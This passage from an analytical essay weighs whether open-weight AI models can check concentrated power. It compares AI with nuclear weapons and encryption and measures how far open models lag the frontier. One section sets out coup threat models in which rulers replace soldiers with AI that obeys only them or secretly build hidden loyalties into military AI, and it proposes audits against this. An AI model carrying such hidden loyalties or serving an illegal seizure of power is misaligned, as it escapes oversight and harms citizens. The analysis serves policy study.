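In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published about ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the novelist George Orwell complained that newspapers kept printing diagrams of protons and neutrons but hardly discussed how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought this difficulty mattered most because despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, whereas "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. By this rule, tanks, battleships and bombers favoured the state, while muskets, rifles and hand grenades favoured ordinary people. Almost any country could produce muskets,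 and Orwell credited them with making the American and French revolutions possible.

George Orwell wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, it might have brought back barbarism or might have ended the centralised police state. Because it was expensive, he expected two or three super-states to acquire it, avoid using it on one another and rule the world between them, leaving everyone else without the power to revolt.

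Knowledge matters in this argument only when it is what would-be makers lack. A testable version of the argument is that uprisings succeed more often when arming a person well enough to fight a government soldier becomes cheaper relative to ordinary incomes.

Orwell allowed for exceptions, and some are large. Governments had cheap rifles too, and European states conquered most of Africa in the age of the rifle because they could supply and train armies that their opponents could not match. After 1945, when Orwell expected subject peoples to have less hope than ever, dozens of colonies became independent. It isn't obvious which weapon was dominant in those years, since the atomic bomb was the most powerful but most fighters carried rifles.

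Many successful movements hardly used weapons. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Some of that gap may exist because people take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless. But Chenoweth and Stephan found that large peaceful movements were better at persuading soldiers and officials to change sides.

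The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that Orwell did not consider what would happen if a super-state collapsed. In August 1991, opponents of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms sent tanks into Moscow to save the Soviet system. Commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, the coup failed within three days, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Its tens of thousands of nuclear weapons did not help leaders whose soldiers would not obey them.

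### Nuclear weapons: public science, scarce material

The US government published a general account of the atomic bomb project on 12 August 1945, three days after it bombed Nagasaki. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote the account, now called the Smyth Report, partly so that citizens could understand the policy choices ahead of them. The report explained the basic science and how the project was organised, but left out much of what someone would need to build a bomb. A Russian translation appeared in early 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies as well as from published science.

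Knowing the science did not bring most countries close to building a bomb. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put the cost of the bomb, together with nine days of war, at $2 billion. More than four-fifths of the bomb project's budget went to two sites that produced the nuclear material, and only about 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. The laboratory judged their design credible, but they had no nuclear material to build it with.

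Eight decades after the Smyth Report, nine states have nuclear weapons. There are so few partly because of the expense, but also because Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes, and many other countries relied on an ally's protection or joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The scarcity of nuclear material and plants helped the treaty work, because inspectors could count the material and visit the plants, but could not have inspected what physicists knew.

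Nuclear weapons limited armies once more than one state had them. North Korea has perhaps a few dozen warheads to the United States' thousands, but even that small arsenal makes invading North Korea far more dangerous. This protects the North Korean government but does nothing for the people who live under it. When a capability spreads only among states, it may make each state safer from the others without making its citizens any freer.

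### Encryption: protection that anyone could copy

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For a long time, governments had most of the expertise in it. In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key even if someone was listening to everything they sent. British intelligence had made similar discoveries a few years earlier but kept them secret.

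The American programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. At the time, US law treated strong encryption as a munition. Investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had exported PGP illegally, and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters printed the program's source code in books, which the export controls did not cover, and volunteers in other countries scanned the pages into computers.

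The controls generally let companies export mass-market products only if their keys were short. The table shows why this limit mattered, assuming an attacker who can try a trillion keys a second and has no better method than trying them all.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits, a common export limit in the 1990s | 1.1 trillion | About 1 second |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About 20 hours |
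| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 11 billion billion years |

Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user. An ordinary home computer could therefore protect a message from the richest state in the world, as long as nobody found a mathematical shortcut. The United States relaxed most of its export controls on encryption in 2000, but they had already weakened products by limiting key length. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys, which let attackers read supposedly secure connections.

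Encryption is the best evidence that open technical knowledge can limit a state's power over individuals. But few people ever used PGP, and most gained protection only when companies built encryption into browsers, phones and messaging apps, so they still depend on those companies to keep it there. States can also get around encryption by breaking into a phone to read messages before it encrypts them, ordering a company to hand over records, or arresting the phone's owner. These methods work well against a few chosen people but are expensive to use on everyone, so encryption limits mass surveillance much more than it protects a particular dissident.

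### The weaknesses found in 2026

All of this assumes that attackers have no shortcut for breaking encryption. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026), Pimpale warned that the public-key encryption behind private messaging and web browsing depends on shaky mathematical assumptions, which AI might overturn. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) had already described two attacks found with AI's help. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other is a new way to attack a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use.

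On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so they have been there from the start. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

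Government agencies gave similar assessments. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks codes and protects classified networks, urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

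VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the AI companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. If they are right, only organisations with enormous resources could carry out such an attack, which would make it more like a nuclear weapon than like PGP. People still using older encryption methods would be safe from ordinary thieves but not from the most powerful states, the opponents that strong encryption was supposed to stop.

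VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues against slowing down. She accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, but says modern cryptography is strong largely because of decades of open research and attempts to break it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If so, a pause would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that an adversary might find anyway.

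Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting the field. Her argument about research is still persuasive, but it doesn't settle who should have the results. Decades of public scrutiny had missed these weaknesses, and when unreleased models found them, a few companies and governments knew about them months before everyone else. Goldwasser is right that delaying disclosure can be necessary while people repair their systems, but during the delay outsiders have to trust that no government will use the secret to read their messages.

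The repair relies on open knowledge. The post-quantum standards are public, so any company can adopt them, and Whitehouse said they already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world was already replacing older encryption methods. But new encryption can't protect messages an intelligence agency has already recorded. If the agency later learns to break the old methods, it could read years of stored conversations.

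### How AI compares

Advanced AI shares some features with each case.

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first one | Billions of dollars and huge plants | A few researchers and programmers | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a great deal of compute |
| Making another | More scarce material | Almost free | Almost free for anyone who has the weights |
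| Using it | Aircraft or missiles, and trained crews | A phone or home computer | One or a few powerful machines for a single copy, data centres for millions |
| Whether a weaker version protects its owner | Yes, if it can survive an attack and reach the enemy | No, but anyone can use a strong one | Depends on the task |

A frontier model is expensive to create, as nuclear weapons are, but cheap to copy, as the encryption program PGP is. An inspector who could account for all plutonium could be fairly sure who had a bomb, but nobody can be sure who has a copy of a model's weights once they are public. Widespread copying would not make power equal, however, because a state with large data centres can run far more copies than its citizens can.

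The last row matters most for whether openness can check power, because open models usually trail the best closed ones. Suppose a ministry's software contains 100 unknown flaws. An attacker's model can find 90 of them, and the ministry's older model can find 60 of those 90. After the ministry fixes its 60, the attacker still has 30 and may need only one. If the ministry gets a model that finds 85 of the 90, five remain. The attacker has to work harder but may still get in. The ministry would do better to add defences that don't depend on finding every flaw, such as keeping its most sensitive records off the network.

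Other tasks don't involve competing against a better model, and for these AI is much more like encryption than nuclear weapons. A journalist with 50,000 leaked documents can search them with an open model on a private computer, and a government with a stronger model can't undo what the journalist finds. A model that is a year out of date may be almost as useful for this work as the newest one.

A small nuclear arsenal protects a state by deterring even a much stronger enemy, because it can do that enemy terrible damage. An open model could protect its owner in the same way only if it could help cause comparable damage. Everyone else with a copy could then cause such damage too, which is the danger Bostrom describes in his vulnerable world argument.

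### If rulers no longer need people

The Moscow coup failed because its leaders needed other people to carry out their orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into AI systems that a government or army later relies on. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

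The fewer people an illegal plan needs, the fewer there are who might refuse to take part or expose it. Suppose a plan requires 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004%. If AI lets ten people carry out the same plan, that chance rises to about 90%. These figures are only an illustration, because real conspirators influence one another.

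*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a related argument about work. Many governments with large oil revenues neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. If AI did most of the valuable work, Drago and Laine argue, governments and companies would similarly lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, who could no longer bargain by threatening to stop working.

The comparison with oil is not straightforward, and one reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the standard account of the resource curse altogether. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have benefited greatly. Among autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths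 in Equatorial Guinea were still at 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences mainly to whether rulers feared a revolt that generous public services might prevent.

People can therefore keep some influence over a government that doesn't need their taxes if institutions are strong or the government fears a revolt. But AI could reduce that fear, since a ruler with automated surveillance and obedient machines might have much less to fear from a revolt than the Sultan of Oman did.

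### Would open models restore the lost leverage?

*AI Risk and the Resource Curse* proposes solving the concentration of AI by making it available to everyone. Drago and Laine also want to give ordinary people AI, but together with stronger democratic institutions and defences against catastrophe.

For workers, the answer depends on whether a person with an AI model can do something valuable that the model can't do alone. As long as people can, open models could help many small businesses survive, and a government that taxes those businesses has a reason to look after them. If people add nothing, most income will go to whoever owns the data centres, land and energy. A free copy of the model would not give a clerk any of these, and a government would lose little if the clerk went on strike.

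Soldiers can limit a leader's power by refusing orders, and open models do even less to replace that check, because releasing them has no effect on whom an army's own machines obey. Laws could require those machines to refuse illegal orders, and independent auditors could check them for hidden loyalties before an army deployed them. Auditors might develop their methods on open models, but they would still need access to the army's secret models.

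Openness most directly reduces exclusive access. If courts, legislators, journalists and rival companies have capable models of their own, a small group gains less from having one. A large enough lead could still be decisive. The 1991 Moscow coup lasted three days, and many such attempts would be over before others could close a gap of several months.

Spreading the capability also helps people who want to cause disorder. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that once open models can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos, a much smaller group could disrupt a country's politics by attacking its digital infrastructure. Governing afterwards would probably be harder, because the group would still need people or machines that obey it. The greater danger may be that someone who already commands an army uses the disorder as an excuse to seize power.

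Greenblatt (2025) prefers arrangements that stop short of giving everyone the model weights. AI companies would have to let outside organisations fine-tune their models, so that users could choose among versions adapted to different interests, and people would have personal AI representatives to help them manage their money and political affairs. This would spread some control over the best models. But the companies, or anyone who took control of them or their data centres, could shut off the service. A parliament that expected to need AI during a coup would be wise to also keep an open model on its own machines, even if that model was less capable.

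## Can open AI models stay close enough to the leaders?

Premise 8 of the case for openness is that open-weight models stay close enough to the frontier to serve as a check, even though they are less capable than the best models. For example, a parliament that keeps an open model in reserve, in case someone cuts off its closed one, would have a less capable backup. Several groups have measured the gap, and their figures for 2026 range from about two months to about eight.

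### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag by taking the best open-weight model available on a given day, finding the last date on which the best closed model was no better, and counting the months in between. The result depends on which tests they use and on what they accept as "no better".

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the highest-scoring open model with earlier leaders. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index. It counted the open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. By this rule, open models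 were on average four months behind, and they scored 8 points below the leader on the same day. The rule is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required a strictly higher score.

In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the average gap since January 2023 at 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and about 7 points. Because that interval is wide and the method has since changed somewhat, comparing this estimate with the newer one doesn't show that open models have fallen further behind. The gap has also varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

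CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *b*, and assumes that:

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

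DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. Both sets of results could be accurate, because they came from different tests. On one set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can train for a public test, deliberately or not, and a test on which every good model scores close to 100% can't show how far apart they are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging the whole history of AI by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, because CAISI used some tests that developers had not seen and chose its tests before it knew the results.

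In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag on hacking alone, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model had to break into step by step. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

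### The latest figures

The most recent comparison, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), used an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The leading open model on that index was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

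In June, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) had extended a straight line through past results on a similar index and projected that the gap would close on that same day, 3 December. He didn't take the forecast very seriously. The average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete, and puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla, which has long promoted open source, estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's line is a good reason not to rely on that projection.

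CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed on par with closed models from six months earlier overall and from four months earlier on hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on an Epoch index of hacking ability.

| Source | Open model or period | What the tests covered | Lag |
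|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Many subjects | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Many subjects | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five subjects, with some unpublished tests | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Several subjects | 6 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
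| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Many subjects | 3 months |

These figures show no clear trend. They differ more by type of test than by date, and a single model's standing can vary widely by task. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best American models in a ranking of how well they build web pages, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tests based on real browser flaws, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi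 K3*, judged it at least four months behind overall and probably six.

### Why the true lag may be longer

Most of these comparisons include only closed models that the public could already use. In November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The two companies used unreleased models to find the cryptographic flaws they announced in December.

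If a company had been using a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that matches it 93 days after release is about six months behind the company. A business choosing a supplier can ignore the extra three months, because it can't buy the unreleased model from anyone. They matter much more to people who worry about what the company, or a government with access, could do with the model. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, open models would soon match everything on the market, and the usual measure of the lag, which starts at release, would fall towards zero while the real lag grew.

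Epoch AI gives this as one of two reasons its estimate may be too low. The other is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, as V4 Pro did in CAISI's tests.

### The same lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose the leading closed models gain 2 points a month on Epoch's index. A model four months behind is then 8 points behind, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the leaders speed up to 4 points a month and the lag stays at four months, the gap becomes 16 points. Followers would have to cut the lag to two months to keep the gap at 8 points.

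The leaders seem to have sped up. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 the following April, a gain of about 1.1 points a month. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, a gain of about 2.2 points a month since April. The comparison is rough because Epoch revises old scores as new results come in. Followers have still sometimes kept pace, and Mozilla put the gap at only 5 points on 1 September, before Fable 5.2 came out. But thezvi had a point that although Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, "the months are denser now", meaning that each month brings more progress.

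### When a lag is harmless and when it isn't

A few months' lag does little harm in noncompetitive work, such as searching leaked documents. Mozilla says open and closed models can both handle tasks of up to about eight hours, but only closed models managed tasks of eight to twelve hours. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic built its business on.

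This should limit what a leading company can charge for last year's abilities. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 for each task it solved reliably, while Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from five months earlier with similar hacking ability, cost $12.50. Some closed models are also cheap, however. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar overall ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

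The leaders can still charge more for whatever open models can't yet do. Each advantage lasts only a few months, but a company that keeps producing new ones can keep charging a premium. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when open models were about four months behind. Some of those customers may have paid for convenience or out of habit rather than for capability, but the lag did not stop Anthropic from growing very fast.

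Even an older model can win a contest if the opponent reacts slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

A lag could matter most if AI does much of the work of improving AI. For example, the leader might gain 8 points in one four-month period, 16 in the next and 32 in the one after that. A follower that repeats the same steps four months later would be 8 points behind at the end of the first period, then 16, then 32. It would still be four months behind, and its own progress would be speeding up, but its model would become less and less useful against the leader's. If the leader can turn a brief advantage into a lasting one, such as control of a market or an army, the follower may never get to use the abilities it was about to reach.

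AI research may not speed up much, because experiments take time and computing power however clever the researcher is. Epoch gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate Epoch (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But developing AI is a different job, and part of it could speed up a lot before anyone can automate all of it.

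### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about 25% and Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, after a decline. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bogaart and colleagues, who count where chips ended up rather than who owns them, put China's share since 2022 at about 10% and the United States' share at 72%.

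Developers can build frontier models on rented compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers or ran social media recommendations. In principle, that leaves plenty for followers to rent, but this may not last. If two companies have 20% of the total and their share grows by a third each year, they will have about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

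So far, followers have stayed close to the leaders with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 2 points lower. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different, but the figure would have to be several times too high for the two training budgets to be similar.

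### Better methods and the value of secrecy

Part of the explanation is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that such algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute it used. Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

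These statements are consistent if compute matters less for the final training run than for the experiments that come before it. A laboratory may have to test hundreds of ideas to find one that works, but someone who already knows which one works can skip the other tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability sixfold each year. A follower that knew all the current methods could then match a four-month-old model with about 55% of the compute its developer used. A follower with a tenth of the compute would have to wait about 15 months. Open models have generally caught up faster than that, so their developers either have more than a tenth of the leaders' training compute or have found other ways to save compute.

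If Kaplan is right, secrecy is worth more to a leading company than outsiders might expect. An employee who moves to a competitor could take knowledge as valuable as a large shipment of chips. Followers who can't learn a method from such an employee have to rediscover it, and they lack the compute to run the necessary experiments. Chip controls would then slow followers mainly by making them worse at research, and the effect might take years to appear.

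Publishing a model's weights does little to counter this secrecy, since others still can't reproduce the training. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. So an open release can give everyone access to current capabilities but not the knowledge needed to build the next model.

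### Distillation, copying and learning

A follower can also learn from a closed model by training on its answers, which is called distilling. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling its models, which Alibaba denies. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 lend the charge some support. Closed models often refuse to write attacks, which may have left Kimi K3 few examples to copy. But a developer that cared more about web pages than hacking might get the same results.

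Outsiders can rarely settle such a dispute by comparing the models. Two models may give similar answers because their developers trained them on the same public text, which now includes a lot of AI output. The accuser's records of who sent which requests would be better evidence, but the accused company would need a chance to challenge them.

There is a good case for treating distillation as ordinary learning from a rival. EMI's competitors bought its scanners and took them apart, and the firms that cloned IBM's PC studied what its software did. A company that distils a model may likewise pay for every answer it uses. The leading developers trained their own models on text written by millions of people, mostly without asking them. In Buterin's terms, distillation is a form of diffusion that still works when a company sells access to a product but hides how it is made.

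The case against it is strongest where a company hides its identity to get around a ban or breaks a contract it agreed to. An economic objection would apply even if everyone behaved honestly. In the Akcigit and Ates model, leaders invest less when followers can copy them immediately. A lag of several months leaves a leader some time to profit, and the companies' spending on chips suggests they still expect to profit. Nobody has shown how short the lag could become before they cut back. Amodei's objection, by contrast, is about getting around limits on chips.

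Distillation is also an unreliable way to keep the leaders in check, because they can restrict it. Outsiders can distill only the models that a company sells access to, so distillation can't help open models catch up with one that stays inside the company. A leader can also limit how many questions a customer may ask, or hide the reasoning behind an answer. If distillation accounts for much of the recent catching up, open models could fall behind quickly once the leading companies restrict access.

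### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful missing data are the dates on which each leading company first had a model of a given ability. Companies could report these dates in confidence to a body such as AISI or CAISI, which would publish the lag between the first private closed model and the first open one without describing anything still secret. Present estimates of the lag are nearly right if companies typically hold a model for a few weeks before releasing it, but they badly understate how far ahead the leaders are if that delay is six months and growing.

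Testers should also run open and closed models through the same unpublished tasks every few months and report both how many months the open models lag and how much their odds of success differ. If the leaders double their pace and the lag stays at four months, the open models are losing ground. To keep up, they would have to cut the lag to two months.

Researchers could estimate how much followers depend on distillation by comparing their performance on tasks that closed models do freely with their performance on tasks that closed models refuse. Followers that rely on distillation should lag further behind on the refused tasks, particularly after a leader tightens its rules. Researchers would have to account for the fact that developers of open models may also put less effort into those tasks. A better test would be possible if a leading company withdrew its best model from sale. If open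 models kept improving at the same rate over the next year, their developers evidently didn't need to distill that model.

Someone should also count how many developers release weights close to the frontier, because any of them may stop. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba releases the weights of some Qwen models but already offers others, including Qwen3-Max, only through an API. By Raschka's figures, if Chinese developers had kept their best models closed, the lag on 3 December would have been as long as 177 days instead of 93.

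## What can the holder of an open AI model do with it?

Open models could keep up with the leaders and still do little to limit their power if few people could use them. Premise 8 of the case for openness therefore also requires that open models be usable without vast compute. Defenders often compare them to open source software, which almost anyone can run and any programmer can change. The comparison holds for only some of the things people do with a model.

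### Weights compared with source code

| What the holder wants to do | With a program's source code | With a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | Usually needs only an ordinary computer | Needs anything from a phone to a large server, depending on the model's size |
| Inspect it | Read the instructions | Look at every number and test the model's behaviour, but not read its reasons |
| Adapt it | Edit the instructions | Train the model further on new examples |
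| Repair it | Find and correct the faulty lines | Train against the fault, then test for side effects |
| Reproduce it | Build the program again from the code | Copy the file; rebuilding the model takes the original data, training code and compute |
| Improve it | Add features a few at a time | Make it better at particular tasks; a much more capable model usually takes a new training run |

Programmers write source code partly for other people to read. It has names, comments and separate parts for separate jobs, so someone looking for the rule that blocks a repair can search for it. A model's weights are numbers set automatically by training. It starts with random weights and runs text through the model. It then measures the error in the model's predictions, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions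 the model gives good answers, but its weights have no labels, and each one usually contributes to many different answers. A researcher can look at every weight and still not know why the model refused a question, or whether a particular phrase would make it behave differently.

Having the weights still helps researchers inspect a model. They can record its internal activity, alter it and see what changes. They can also repeat a test months later on exactly the same model, which an API customer can't be sure of doing.

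People can adapt a model without understanding its weights, because they only have to supply examples and let training do the nudging. A common shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a square table of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA learns two thin tables, *A* with *r* columns and *B* with *r* rows, and the model then uses:

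adapted weights = *W* + *AB*

With *d* = 7,168 and *r* = 16, *W* has 51.4 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together have 229,376, or 0.45% as many. Whoever trained the addition can share it as a small file, like a software patch. This supports premise 5, that a skilled minority can easily pass on its changes.

Repairing a model is less reliable than repairing ordinary software, where a programmer who corrects a line of code can often work out what else depends on it. Training a model against one fault may leave the fault in place when someone words the question differently, or make the model worse at something else, and the holder can find this out only by testing.

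Rebuilding a model from scratch is harder still. Moonshot AI's page on Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), of which the model uses 104 billion for each token. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. A hospital that trained Kimi K3 further on 100 million tokens of medical notes would need about 6 × 10^19 operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot used over 90,000 times as many to train Kimi K2.5, an earlier and smaller model.

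### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 stores most of its weights in four bits each, and the whole model takes up about 1.56 terabytes. To run at a useful speed, it must fit entirely in the memory of specialised chips, with room left for the text it is processing. A user's post on Moonshot AI's page for the model summarises the guidance for vLLM, a program that runs such models. The minimum it gives is eight Nvidia B300 chips, which together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, or eight comparable AMD chips. Nvidia's B200 has less memory, so the model needs 16 of those.

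The often-cited figure of 64 chips is for services with many users. Northflank, a company that rents out computing infrastructure, says Moonshot recommends at least 64 for such services and has published no official minimum.

At an assumed rent of $5 an hour per chip, eight chips would cost about $350,000 a year and 64 about $2.8 million. The cost of each answer depends on how busy the machine is. If the eight-chip server produced 100 tokens a second for each user, one person using it alone would pay about $111 per million tokens. If 50 people used it at once without slowing it down, the cost would fall to about $2.22 per million.

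Much smaller models are also available. By November 2026, Willison was running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, on his laptop. At four bits each, its weights would take up about 13.5 gigabytes. The table shows roughly what different holders could do.

| Holder | What it could run without help | What it could change | What it would still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | A model like Qwen 3.8 27B on a good laptop | Small additions, probably trained on a rented chip | Someone else's server for anything as large as Kimi K3 |
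| University | Kimi K3 on one server, for perhaps a few dozen people at once | Smaller models freely; Kimi K3 with more chips, because training takes more memory than running | Research funding |
| Large firm | Kimi K3 for all its staff | Versions trained on its own records | Engineers who can keep the system working |
| Small state | Kimi K3 for its main public services, in its own data centre | Versions for its language and laws | Foreign chips, and permission to import them |

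A state can therefore use a model it already has without depending on foreign AI companies, at a price most governments could afford. It still depends on Nvidia or AMD for additional or replacement chips.

### Renting an open model from someone else

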